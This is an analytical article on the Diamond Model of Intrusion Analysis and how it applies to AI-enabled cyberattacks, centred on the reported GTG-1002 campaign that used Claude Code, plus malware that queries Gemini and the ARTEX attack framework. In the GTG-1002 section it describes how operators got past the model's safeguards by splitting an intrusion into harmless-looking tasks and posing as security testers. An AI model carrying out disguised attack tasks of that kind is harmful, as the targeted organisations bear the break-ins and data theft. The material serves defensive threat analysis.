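# The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis and AI-enabled cyber threats

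## What is the Diamond Model and how do analysts use it?

The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis is a method for describing and investigating attacks on computer systems. An analyst breaks an attack into single steps and records four things about each, which are drawn as the corners of a diamond: the adversary, the capability (the tools and techniques used), the infrastructure that delivered the capability, and the victim. Sergio Caltagirone, Andrew Pendergast and Christopher Betz published the model in 2013 in *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis*, a technical report of the US Department of Defense. It has since become common in threat intelligence, the evidence-based analysis of who attacks computer systems, how, and against whom. The three wrote with human attackers in mind, but researchers have begun to apply the model to AI as well. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), for example, adapts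 it to AI systems that have escaped human control, in part because practitioners already use it.

### The problem with lists

Defenders commonly record details of past attacks as indicators, such as an IP address, a domain name or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. They load these into detection systems, which raise an alert when they find a match. Caltagirone and colleagues objected to representing an intrusion as "a flat and simple list of technical indicators", because a list leaves out how its items are related. An analyst cannot tell from an IP address alone whether the attacker owned the server or had hijacked it, whom else they reached through it, or what they were after. Addresses also change hands. Oosthoek and Doerr (2020) point out in *Cyber Threat Intelligence* that an attacker may abandon an address in a cloud data centre, and the next, innocent customer to use it will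 then set off false alarms.

Indicators can still be very useful. After a breach of the German parliament in 2015, the address from which the attackers controlled their malware became public. A year later, the US Democratic National Committee, the World Anti-Doping Agency and Angela Merkel's party discovered intruders in their networks. According to Oosthoek and Doerr, an alert on that address would have exposed the intruders early. The case for the Diamond Model is therefore that indicators should be kept together with their context. "The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis" argues that defenders increasingly need to know whether the same adversary will return as part of a campaign, which a list of indicators cannot show.

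Analysts also lacked a written method and learned largely from stories and case studies. Caltagirone and colleagues, who were analysts themselves, began by asking what method their own work followed.

### Events and their features

The model's basic unit is the event, a single time-bound step in which an adversary uses a capability over infrastructure against a victim. The delivery of a phishing email is one event, and the malware running when an employee opens the attachment is another. Analysts can link one adversary's events against one victim in causal order to form an activity thread.

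The word "adversary" covers two roles. The adversary operator carries out the intrusion, and the adversary customer stands to benefit from it. One person can be both. A well-funded customer can direct several operators against the same victim, each with separate tools and servers, so an analyst who tracks only operators may see unrelated attacks. "The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis" describes the adversary feature as likely to be empty for most events, at least when a defender first discovers them.

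Capability is a deliberately broad category, ranging from guessing passwords by hand to the most sophisticated automated techniques. It includes command and control, the channels and signals an adversary uses to steer malware inside a victim's network.

Infrastructure means the physical or logical communication structures that the adversary uses to deliver a capability, control it and get results back. The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis mostly gives examples such as IP addresses, domain names and email accounts, but it also lists USB sticks that someone finds in a car park and plugs into a work computer. The adversary owns or fully controls Type 1 infrastructure. An intermediary, such as the owner of a hijacked home computer or a compromised email account, controls Type 2 infrastructure, knowingly or not. Victims typically see Type 2 infrastructure and mistake it for the adversary, so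 it hides the origin of an attack well. Service providers, such as internet providers and domain registrars, keep both types available.

The Diamond Model distinguishes the victim persona (the people or organisation under attack) from the victim asset (the networks, machines and accounts against which the adversary uses a capability). Assets such as webmail accounts and cloud storage can be outside the persona's control. A server that is the victim in one event may serve as Type 2 infrastructure in the next, so the machine under attack may not belong to the organisation that the adversary ultimately wants to reach.

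Formally, an event *E* is a tuple (an ordered list) that pairs every feature with a confidence value *c*:

*E* = ⟨ (adversary, *c*₁), (capability, *c*₂), (infrastructure, *c*₃), (victim, *c*₄), (start time, *c*₅), (end time, *c*₆), (phase, *c*₇), (result, *c*₈), (direction, *c*₉), (methodology, *c*₁₀), (resources, *c*₁₁) ⟩

Six meta-features follow the four core features, and one of them, the timestamp, takes up two entries. Phase is the event's place in the sequence of the attack. Result can be as simple as success, failure or unknown. Direction records which way the activity ran, for instance from victim to infrastructure. Methodology is the general class of activity, such as a port scan, and resources are whatever the event needed from outside. Caltagirone and colleagues leave the confidence value undefined because organisations understand confidence differently. Analysts can expand any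 entry into a list. The victim, for example, might become an organisation, a host address, a hostname, an application and a network port, each with its own confidence value. Blank entries show an analyst what to look for next.

An event is also a small graph in which five edges connect the four features: adversary to capability, adversary to infrastructure, infrastructure to capability, infrastructure to victim, and capability to victim. An edge means that an analyst can normally discover something about one feature from the other. No edge connects adversary and victim because the technical traces of an attack link them only through a capability or infrastructure.

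The extended model fills that gap with a non-technical feature, called social-political, on the axis between adversary and victim. This feature records what the adversary needs or wants and what the victim has that would satisfy it. A technology feature on the other axis, between capability and infrastructure, records what lets the two work together, such as the web protocol HTTP or the domain name system (DNS), which translates domain names into IP addresses.

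### Seven axioms

The authors build the model on seven axioms, here in shortened form:

1. In every intrusion event an adversary takes a step towards an intended goal, using a capability over infrastructure against a victim, with some result.
2. There are adversaries, inside and outside organisations, who try to compromise computer systems to further their intent and satisfy their needs.
3. Every system, and so every victim asset, has vulnerabilities and exposures.
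4. Every malicious activity has at least two phases, which must succeed in order.
5. Every intrusion event needs one or more external resources before it can succeed.
6. Adversary and victim always stand in some relationship, even if it is distant, fleeting or indirect.
7. Some adversaries have the motivation, resources and capabilities to keep up an attack for a long time against resistance.

As worded, Axiom 2 means only that purposeful adversaries exist. Axiom 1 is stronger because it gives every event an intended goal. Caltagirone and colleagues include intent in the social-political feature rather than giving it its own entry in the tuple. They suggest that analysts may be able to deduce it, for example from what a set of victims has in common.

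Analysts can use Axiom 5, that every intrusion event requires external resources, to find missing steps in an attack. These resources can be software, knowledge, a stolen password, hardware, money, electricity or a network path to the victim. In the paper's worked example, an attacker takes over the computer of a network administrator at one company and uses it to search the web for important research. The search leads them to a second company, whose chief research officer then receives an infected email from the administrator's account. To send that email, the attacker needed the officer's address and some knowledge of their role, but none of the observed events shows how they got either. The analyst therefore hypothesises that the attacker read the administrator's contact list, then checks the computer's logs for evidence of this.

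Axiom 6 is based on an economic view of the relationship between adversary and victim. The victim unwittingly supplies a product, such as business secrets, financial details or computing power, and the adversary consumes it. How badly the adversary needs the product, and whether another victim could supply it, helps determine how hard they will fight to keep access. "The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis" distinguishes victims of opportunity, whose loss the adversary would hardly notice, from victims of interest, whom the adversary would spend resources to regain. Knowing the relationship can also suggest nontechnical remedies. In the "Berferd" case, which the security researcher Bill Cheswick documented, a phone call to the hackers' mothers ended the hacking after technical measures and attempts at public shaming had failed.

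### Pivoting from one feature to the next

Pivoting means using one known feature, together with a data source, to discover another. The authors say that the diamond itself emerged from working through such chains. Their standard illustration has five steps:

1. A company finds malware on its network, so the victim has led to a capability.
2. An analyst takes the malware apart and finds the domain name that it contacts for instructions. The capability has led to infrastructure.
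3. A DNS lookup turns the domain name into the IP address of the controlling server, a second piece of infrastructure.
4. The company's firewall logs reveal other machines on its network that have contacted this address. These are further victims.
5. The registration details of the address point to an owner, who may be the adversary.

Each step depends on a different source of data, and any of them can fail. *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* claims only that the edges mark possible discoveries. Step 5 looks the weakest because attackers often register infrastructure under false details, although a false name that recurs can still link several servers to one persona. If the server is Type 2 infrastructure, its registered owner may also be a victim.

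An investigation can start from any corner of the diamond. Most organisations take a victim-centred approach because they monitor their own networks. The Honeynet Project does so deliberately. Its members set up computers for attackers to break into, then publish what they learn about the attackers' tools and servers. In another case, analysts expected a particular adversary to target Himalayan users, so they monitored services for those users and gathered new information on the adversary's malware and infrastructure when the attacks came.

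Antivirus companies tend to take a capability-centred approach. Kaspersky's analysts began their "Red October" investigation with a piece of malware, searched their detection database to find more than 1,000 associated files, and used those files to identify more control servers. They then took over parts of that infrastructure so that infected machines reported to them, which let them identify victims around the world, including embassies and military bodies.

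The security company Command Five took an infrastructure-centred approach in its "SKHack" investigation. Its analysts looked up the registration records of the domains that the malware contacted and found many other domains with the same registrant. Some were not part of the attack, so defenders could block them before the adversary used them.

An adversary-centred approach, monitoring the adversary directly, is probably the most fruitful and certainly the hardest to arrange. The FBI monitored the phone calls and modem traffic of the "Phonemasters" hacking group, which revealed its victims, its tools and other people involved. Few defenders have that kind of access, and *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* warns that some who tracked adversaries too closely have suffered for it.

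These methods work best when a single adversary runs the whole intrusion. Cisco Talos, the threat-intelligence group of the networking company Cisco, reports a shift towards attacks in which separate groups handle separate stages. In its hypothetical scenario, one group writes malware that steals information, another buys it, a third distributes it for a fee per infection, and a ransomware group buys access to a valuable victim. The distributor serves other customers from the same servers, so an analyst who pivots from those servers will also find the other customers' malware and victims, and may attribute everything to one adversary. The distinction between operator and customer does not quite cover this case, because the ransomware group never commissioned the original break-in. Cisco Talos proposes drawing a separate diamond for each party and connecting them through a "Relationship Layer",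 with labels such as "purchased from" and "handover from". Its real example is the ToyMaker campaign, in which one group broke in for money and handed the access to the Cactus ransomware group.

### The kill chain and MITRE ATT&CK

Two other frameworks often appear alongside the Diamond Model. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the defence company Lockheed Martin introduced the cyber kill chain in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns* (2011). It divides an intrusion into seven phases: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, each with an identifier. In *An Interview Study on Third-Party Cyber Threat Hunting Processes* (2024), government threat hunters named ATT&CK as the framework their teams used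 most. The kill chain gives the order of an attack, ATT&CK gives standard names for what the attacker did, and the Diamond Model relates the attacker to tools, servers and victims. Ferazza's *Cyber Kill Chain, MITRE ATT&CK, and the Diamond Model* (2022) places the Diamond Model in "an entirely different domain" because the model deals with the analyst's own reasoning.

The Diamond Model, the kill chain and ATT&CK combine easily. Ferazza invents a pharmaceutical company whose researchers receive emails with a malicious link. The emails belong to the delivery phase of the kill chain and count as spear-phishing with a link in ATT&CK. The analysts record these labels as the phase and methodology of a Diamond event, with the company as victim and the sending servers as infrastructure. They then find enough overlap with earlier events to suspect APT29, a known hacking group, and look up the group's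 other techniques in ATT&CK. Because the evidence is fictitious, the exercise shows that the frameworks can be used together, but not how much each contributes.

### Does it make analysts better?

Caltagirone and colleagues claim that their model makes analysis more effective, efficient and accurate, but they report no test of this. They write that analysts had used the model for decades without knowing it, and the investigations they cite, including Red October and SKHack, predate the paper. These cases are therefore decent evidence that the model describes how good analysts already work, but not that learning it improves anyone's work. They also concede that the model was "cognitive and highly manual" and would be many times more useful with automation.

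Some of the later praise comes from interested parties. Pendergast co-founded ThreatConnect, a threat-intelligence vendor that promotes the paper on its website. He now works for Dataminr, which calls the model a cornerstone of the field and presents its own product as a way to apply it. Oosthoek and Doerr, who are more independent, credit the Diamond Model and similar frameworks with helping threat intelligence mature. They also find that most daily analysis still starts from incoming alerts and raw data, without a prior hypothesis. Security companies' published investigations provide little evidence of the model's value because, as Ferazza notes, the companies do not disclose in detail which model they used or how it helped. Academics have also applied the model, as in *A Diamond Model Analysis on Twitter's Biggest Hack* (2023), but a study of one case provides no basis for comparison.

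No published experiment appears to compare analysts who use the Diamond Model with analysts who do not. The nearest one, *'Give Me Structure'* (Kersten, Mulders and colleagues, 2023), tested a different procedure, a four-stage process for the junior analysts who sort incoming alerts, developed with a commercial security operations centre in Eindhoven. Ten of these analysts each decided whether 80 alerts, from a pool of 200, were worth passing on. Those who followed the process were 2.5 times as likely to reach an accurate assessment as those who did not.

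This large effect gives some reason to think that structure helps beginners. But the sample was only ten people at one centre, and a more senior analyst there supplied both the first version of the process and the answers that counted as correct. Sorting single alerts is also very different from tracing an adversary across several intrusions, which is what the Diamond Model is for. Evidence on structured analytic techniques in general is less encouraging. The blog post *Actionable Intelligence* cites research that found mixed results on whether they reduce confirmation bias, and signs that they can make judgements less consistent and more prone to error.

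## Where does an AI system fit in the model when people use it to attack?

In September 2025, the AI company Anthropic discovered that hackers were attacking about 30 organisations with Claude Code, a tool that lets its AI model Claude write software and run commands. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) lists technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among the targets, and confirms that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. The company calls the group GTG-1002 and judges that the Chinese state sponsored it. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry responded that China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

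The hackers had built a framework around Claude. An operator entered a target, and the framework split the attack into small technical tasks for several instances of Claude. Each task looked harmless by itself, and the operators claimed to work for security firms testing defences. Claude reached its tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to other software. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source security programs, such as network scanners and password crackers.

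Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per hacking campaign. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it to enter a network. The operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Claude also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

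The 80 to 90% figure is hard to assess. Anthropic based it on the pace, volume and pattern of activity but did not publish a calculation. The figure also seems to leave out the work of building the framework. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people did this work and called it the hardest part of the system.

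### One event from the campaign

Anthropic organised its account by attack phase and did not use the Diamond Model, so the placements here are an interpretation of its evidence. The table describes one event, the use of an exploit to enter a victim's network.

| Feature | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | GTG-1002, which Anthropic judges to be Chinese and state-sponsored | The operators' names and much of the evidence for attribution |
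| Capability | An exploit that Claude wrote for a flaw in an internet-facing system | The exploit itself and the names of the tools |
| Infrastructure | Dedicated servers running security-testing tools | Their addresses, domain names and owners |
| Victim | One of about 30 organisations | Its name and the software with the flaw |
| Time and phase | September 2025, exploitation | The date and hour |
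| Result and direction | Success, from infrastructure to victim | Confirmation from the victim |
| Methodology | Exploiting a public-facing application | Details that would help others detect it |
| Resources | Access to Claude, the framework and open-source tools | How the group obtained its Claude accounts |

Even the infrastructure entry is uncertain. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* lists the servers as compromised infrastructure, which would make them Type 2, controlled by an intermediary. Anthropic calls them only "dedicated penetration testing systems", which could equally mean that the group owned or rented them. Vectra AI's *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection* reports Anthropic's later disclosure that the operator ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, a version of Linux designed for security testing.

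Without an address, a file or a domain name, outside defenders have nothing to pivot from. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont's main complaint was that the report contained nothing defenders could act on. He added that they could already detect the off-the-shelf techniques it described. A specialist who goes by djnn objected that outsiders could verify little of the report, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has agreements, but did not want to make them public.

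Klein also gave CyberScoop some of the missing evidence for the attribution. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared inactive on a Chinese holiday. Klein said he could not reveal everything. The overlaps would be the strongest evidence, but outsiders cannot check them without the underlying data.

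Other critics doubted the story as a whole. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Being right about the company's motives would not show that the campaign was invented. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group refused to believe that attackers could get models to do what nobody else could, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*.

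Later evidence has made that second doubt hard to sustain. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that a suspected Chinese-linked group used autonomous testing agents against a Japanese technology firm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several more groups working much as GTG-1002 did and, unlike the 2025 report, includes indicators. The complaint about missing evidence in the 2025 report is still valid.

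The group's intent is also in dispute. Anthropic describes the campaign as espionage, but Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose maker was likely to catch them. She suggested that they wanted publicity, as a message to Washington. This is speculation, but if it is right, the entry for the social-political feature would change, because the group would have valued its victims less for their secrets than for the attention that attacking them would bring.

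### Four possible places for Claude

Claude fits most naturally under Capability, because that feature is broad enough to cover any tool. MITRE ATT&CK similarly lists Claude Code under "Obtain Capabilities: Artificial Intelligence" and describes the adversary using it at nearly every step.

This placement shows what the adversary could do to a victim, but it gives analysts few ways to pivot. Victims usually see the exploits and scanners but not the AI model that controls them. The code sometimes contains clues. Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded with high confidence that criminals had used AI to develop one exploit, partly because its code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Such clues indicate only that someone used an AI model, and unrelated people use the same models.

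Caltagirone and colleagues suggest recording a capability's capacity, meaning every vulnerability and exposure it can use. This list may be short for a conventional exploit, but no analyst could complete it for an AI model that can write new exploits on request.

Claude can arguably also be treated as infrastructure. The hackers sent instructions and stolen data through Anthropic's service without Anthropic knowing their purpose, so the service resembles Type 2 infrastructure. MITRE ATT&CK's entry describes data leaving "over Claude". But Type 2 infrastructure is normally what the victim sees, and here the victim would have seen the testing servers.

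Anthropic itself is closer to a service provider, although that definition does not fit perfectly either, because service providers only keep infrastructure available and Anthropic's product did much of the attacking. Classifying Anthropic this way helps by directing analysts to the provider's records. From the accounts, Anthropic could discover targets, notify victims and study the operators' working hours, none of which a victim could do without Anthropic's help.

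Access to Claude also counts as a resource, since the attack depended on it. Following Axiom 5, an analyst would then ask how the group got that access. Anthropic found that other attackers had stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a paid AI service, and used the owners' accounts to run their attacks. An analyst who pivots from such an account to its owner will find another victim.

The label "resource" is too broad for Claude, because it also covers electricity and office space. An analyst who recorded Claude only as a resource would omit that it worked out which stolen passwords opened which systems.

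The most radical option is to treat Claude as the adversary operator and the people using it as the adversary customer, since Claude carried out most of the intrusion. This would also discourage analysts from assuming that a large amount of activity means a large team. Klein estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken about ten people.

However, the 2013 paper defines the operator as the "actual 'hacker' or person(s)" carrying out the intrusion, and the adversary as whoever uses a capability to achieve their intent. The people who chose the targets had that intent, and they concealed it from Claude. If Anthropic is right about state sponsorship, the state was their customer, so the operator and customer roles are both already filled. Naming Claude as the operator would also make attacks harder to group, because analysts would combine unrelated groups that used the same model.

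The most useful record of GTG-1002 therefore lists people as the operators, Claude as a capability in the events it carried out, access to Claude as a resource, and Anthropic as a service provider under infrastructure. The Diamond Model allows all of these classifications at once because Caltagirone and colleagues do not present their subcategories as a complete taxonomy.

### Malware that calls a model

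The case for treating an AI model as infrastructure is much stronger when malware contacts the model from the victim's machine. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes HONESTCUE, malware that, while running, sends a prewritten request to Google's model Gemini. Gemini returns source code, which HONESTCUE compiles and runs in memory. That code downloads and starts another piece of malware. The request looks innocent out of context, and the generated program leaves no file on disk for a defender to find.

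Google does not place HONESTCUE in the Diamond Model, but doing so is fairly easy. The malware is the capability. Gemini's interface is infrastructure because it delivers part of that capability, and Google is the unwitting intermediary that controls it. Unlike in the GTG-1002 campaign, the victim's machine communicates with the model directly. A defender may therefore be able to find the traffic in network logs, then look for other machines that contact Gemini for no obvious reason. Google might also be able to find further infections through the account that the malware uses.

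Both pivots could fail. Legitimate programs contact Gemini too, so the traffic alone is weak evidence, and Google thinks HONESTCUE was designed to undermine network-based detection. Attackers can also change accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that PROMPTSPY, an Android malware program, can receive new Gemini keys while running. HONESTCUE may not have reached this stage of use. Google could not connect it to a known group and suspects that one person or a small team was still testing the idea.

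### Activity threads and human decisions

A single event cannot show how the steps of an attack depend on one another. For this, analysts use an activity thread. Formally, it is a directed graph *AT* = (*V*, *A*), where *V* is the set of events, ordered by phase, and *A* is the set of arcs between them. An arc runs from event *x* to event *y* only if *x* directly preceded *y* and the adversary succeeded at *y* because of *x*. Each arc has four labels:

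⟨ confidence, and/or, hypothetical/actual, provides ⟩

Confidence is how sure the analyst is that *x* led to *y*. "And" means *y* required *x*, while "or" means *x* was one of several possible routes. The third label shows whether evidence supports the link or the analyst only suspects it. The last names what *x* provided for *y*, such as a password.

A thread for GTG-1002 might look like this. It combines examples that Anthropic does not tie to a single victim, and italics mark where people made decisions:

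1. Claude scans the target's systems and lists its services. *An operator chose the target.*
2. Claude finds a flaw, writes an exploit and tests it.
3. Claude uses the exploit to enter the network. *An operator approved this.*
4. Claude collects passwords and certificates inside the network. *Operators authorised this stage.*
5. Claude uses them to reach other systems. *An operator reviewed the credentials and approved their use.*
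6. Claude creates a backdoor account, searches databases and sorts the contents by intelligence value.
7. The group takes the selected data. *An operator approved the final selection.*
8. Other teams take over the access. Anthropic has evidence that suggests this but does not confirm it.

An analyst might label the arc from step 2 to step 3 ⟨high, and, actual, working exploit⟩. The arc from step 6 to step 8 might be ⟨low, or, hypothetical, backdoor account⟩, because the other teams could have received a different form of access.

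Claude's errors make the last label less reliable. During the campaign, Claude kept detailed notes on the systems it had discovered, the passwords it had collected and the progress of each attack. An analyst who obtained these notes could reconstruct a whole thread from them, including steps that never worked. Links that rest only on such notes should remain hypothetical until analysts confirm them in the victim's logs.

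The operators' approvals are not events, because approving the next step does nothing directly to the victim. Neither the arc labels nor an event's eleven standard entries record approvals. The adversary entry identifies who was responsible for a step, but not whether that person chose it, approved it or knew nothing about it.

Caltagirone and colleagues let users add meta-features, and suggest adding the source of the data and the analyst who recorded the event. A twelfth entry, ⟨decision, *c*₁₂⟩, could have values such as "person chose", "person approved", "AI system chose" and "unknown".

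This would help answer a question that Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, asked about GTG-1002: how often did people have to intervene? We can't tell from the 80 to 90% figure, because a person can do very little of the work and still make every important choice. But the new entry would often be hard to fill in, since victims cannot see the approvals. Even Anthropic's descriptions seem to differ. In its example of an exploit, the operator gives approval after Claude has tested the exploit, whereas Klein told CyberScoop that a person reviewed the list of discovered systems before any penetration testing began.

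### What would the attackers have to replace?

A thread can also help defenders choose countermeasures. Caltagirone and colleagues ask which components the adversary would have to replace, how much money, time and retraining that would take, and how much readiness the adversary would lose. The best countermeasures use few of the defenders' resources and force the adversary to use many more of its own.

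Anthropic can ban accounts with little effort, but attackers may also be able to replace them easily. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw one Chinese-linked group try to use a script that registers premium AI accounts automatically, and another use tools that pool accounts from several AI companies. A ban also leaves the attackers' framework intact. Anthropic improved its detection systems after the GTG-1002 campaign, which probably creates more work for the group than a ban does, because it would have to rework its prompts or adapt the framework to another model.

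Notifying victims creates more work for defenders, because each organisation has to investigate its network, fix the flaw, change passwords and remove any backdoors. If an organisation succeeds, GTG-1002 loses its access, and so does any team that received access from it. The group must then repeat much of the thread against a victim that is now on guard. However, AI reduces the effort this takes. If Anthropic's example is typical, a new break-in might take a few hours of Claude's time and a few minutes of an operator's. Notification also cannot recover data that the group has already taken.

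Sharing indicators can force a group to replace its servers and addresses, but it works less well against GTG-1002's common open-source tools, because legitimate security testers use them too. Anthropic shared indicators privately, so fewer defenders could benefit, though this may have delayed when the group learned what it had to replace.

AI can also make malware easier to replace. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and rebuilt it until the products no longer did. Attackers once needed skilled labour to get around a new detection rule, but may now need only another automated round of changes.

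For GTG-1002, the framework would probably have been the hardest component to replace, because people had to build it. The group still had it after the account bans, victim notification and sharing of indicators. By September 2026 attackers no longer needed to build one from scratch, because downloadable public tools such as PentAGI reproduced much of the same system, according to Anthropic.

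## Can analysts still link attacks to one attacker when AI does much of the work?

An activity thread covers one adversary and one victim. To recognise the same adversary in an attack on someone else, analysts use an activity group, which is a set of events or threads that share features or processes. Groups are easier to get wrong than threads because their members are linked by similarity rather than by cause and effect. Analysts can form a group without naming anyone. They may conclude that one unknown attacker carried out ten break-ins and leave attribution, the judgement that a particular person, group or state was behind them, until they have more evidence.

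### How analysts form a group

Caltagirone and colleagues begin with an analytic problem, such as which events the same adversary probably carried out. A different problem, such as which pieces of malware share an author, needs different evidence. The analyst then picks the relevant features and weights each by its importance. The result is a feature vector:

*FV* = ⟨ ⟨*f*₁, *w*₁⟩, ⟨*f*₂, *w*₂⟩, …, ⟨*f*ₙ, *w*ₙ⟩ ⟩

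Every weight *w* is above 0 and at most 1. A grouping function takes the problem *PR*, the feature vector and the set *ET* of all events and threads, and sorts them into activity groups:

*AGC*(*PR*, *FV*, *ET*) → {*AG*₁, *AG*₂, …, *AG*ₙ}

"The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis" (2013) prescribes no particular grouping function, on the grounds that different problems will need different ones. The paper's example function finds threads that contain a certain three-step process, then groups those that also share an IP address and a piece of malware. From 17 events and threads, it forms three groups and leaves three items ungrouped.

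Caltagirone and colleagues warn that two unrelated activities can overlap because both attackers use a public tool or rent space from the same hosting company. When analysts add an unrelated break-in to a group, the error spreads, because they then match new events against that break-in's features and add more unrelated events. Analysts therefore need to re-examine their groups from time to time, along with the features and weights they used to form them.

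Analysts can also match attacks by process alone. In the paper's example, an attacker searches the web for a company's network administrators, emails them an infected attachment, runs a particular exploit and has the infected machine report to a server. Another attack can fit this pattern even if it uses new addresses and malware and includes other steps in between. Caltagirone and colleagues say such patterns come from human habit, because people are drawn to what is comfortable and familiar, and leaders of large organisations impose policies on their staff.

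### Agents without the attacker's habits

David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, argues in *How AI agents could make threat attribution harder* that AI agents make it harder to recognise attackers by their habits. Human attackers reuse scripts and solve similar problems in recognisable ways, whereas an agent may choose whatever looks most effective in the network it is attacking. Two unrelated attackers who use the same agent against similar Microsoft systems could then leave very similar traces. One attacker's traces could also differ from victim to victim.

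Kasabji still considers tactics and techniques useful for detecting attacks. He is concerned about the procedure, the specific way an attacker carries out a technique. He offers no data, so his concern is a prediction, but the spread of public attack frameworks gives it some support.

The clearest case is ARTEX, an open-source framework that can turn any large language model into a hacking tool. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that its developer released it in August 2026 and that both criminals and state hackers adopted it. The developer later removed it from GitHub, but copies and a commercial version still circulate. The FBI's November alert, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), mentions financially motivated attacks on South Korean financial institutions and a supply-chain attack on customers of a cloud backup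 service. It also cites researchers who found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet.

AI-enabled attacks look similar enough that in December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) listed signs that distinguish ARTEX from other frameworks. ("Super Intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) One sign is the word "artex" in the user agent, the label a program uses to identify itself to a web server. These signs help a defender recognise the tool, but an analyst who treated them as signs of a single attacker would group thieves and spies together.

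### An invented example

Suppose an analyst compares attacks by three features, giving infrastructure a weight of 1.0, capability 0.5 and process 0.5. The analyst groups two attacks if the weights of their matching features add up to at least half the total of 2.0. After some false matches, the analyst cuts the process weight to 0.1, which lowers the total to 1.6.

| Invented case | Matching features | Process weight 0.5 | Process weight 0.1 |
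|---|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated attackers use the same tools and agent | Capability and process | 1.0/2.0 = 0.5: wrongly grouped | 0.6/1.6 = 0.375: correctly separated |
| One attacker changes servers but keeps the same tools and agent | Capability and process | 1.0/2.0 = 0.5: correctly grouped | 0.6/1.6 = 0.375: wrongly separated |
| One attacker changes servers, tools and process | None | 0/2.0 = 0: wrongly separated | 0/1.6 = 0: wrongly separated |

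Reducing the weight corrects the result in the first case but makes the second one wrong. No choice of weights can get both right, because the same features match in both cases and the scores will always be equal. The analyst needs another kind of evidence to tell the two cases apart.

Kasabji argues that a person or organisation still defines the objective, selects the targets, decides which information is valuable and sets the acceptable risk. He expects attribution to rely more on these choices, on the timing of campaigns and on the political context.

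To test this, suppose the analyst in the example restores the process weight to 0.5 and adds a fourth feature, the type of target, with a weight of 1.0, which brings the total to 3.0. If the unrelated attackers pursue different types of target, they score 1.0/3.0, or 0.33, and the analyst separates them. If the attacker who changed servers pursues the same type of target as before, the two attacks score 2.0/3.0, or 0.67, and the analyst correctly groups them.

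The added feature does not help when an attacker changes everything except the type of target, because the score is still only 0.33. The feature also fails when two attackers want the same thing. Many governments would like to read a foreign ministry's email, and two of them using the same agent would score 0.67.

Attackers could also use AI to mislead analysts. Kasabji points out that an operator could tell an agent to imitate another group's techniques, naming conventions and working hours, and to vary its behaviour between victims. Attackers have long planted false clues by hand, but an agent could do it more consistently and on a larger scale. Targets are probably harder to fake, since an attacker who breaks into the wrong organisations does not get what they came for. But automation makes it easier to attack a few extra organisations as decoys.

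Kasabji also proposes studying how an attack system makes decisions, which he calls "Agentic Operational Patterns". An analyst might record how many times an agent fails before it changes strategy, or whether it waits for human approval before taking disruptive actions. Analysts could use these patterns to identify a group that built its own framework, as GTG-1002 did, but if the group used a public framework like ARTEX, they might again identify only the tool.

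### Anthropic's study of 832 accounts

The largest relevant dataset comes from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an Anthropic study of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers matched each account's actions to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, which produced 13,873 observations. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques.

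Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which combines the attacker's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. They added these parts instead of multiplying them, so a zero in one part does not make the whole score zero. For example, someone who builds working malware with Claude still gets a substantial score even if Anthropic knows of no victim. The score measures how much concern a case deserves and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

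Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, and the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score. Squaring these figures suggests that each accounts for less than a tenth of the variation. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts used, and several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues attribute GTG-1002's score to the way its framework chained techniques together, which ATT&CK has no identifiers for.

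Anthropic included only banned accounts about which it had enough detail, so the sample leaves out attackers it missed and those who used other companies' models. Correlations among accounts that were all bad enough to ban may differ from those among attackers in general. Anthropic also designed the score and made the model's contribution one of its parts, so attackers who hand more work to Claude will tend to score higher because of how the score is defined.

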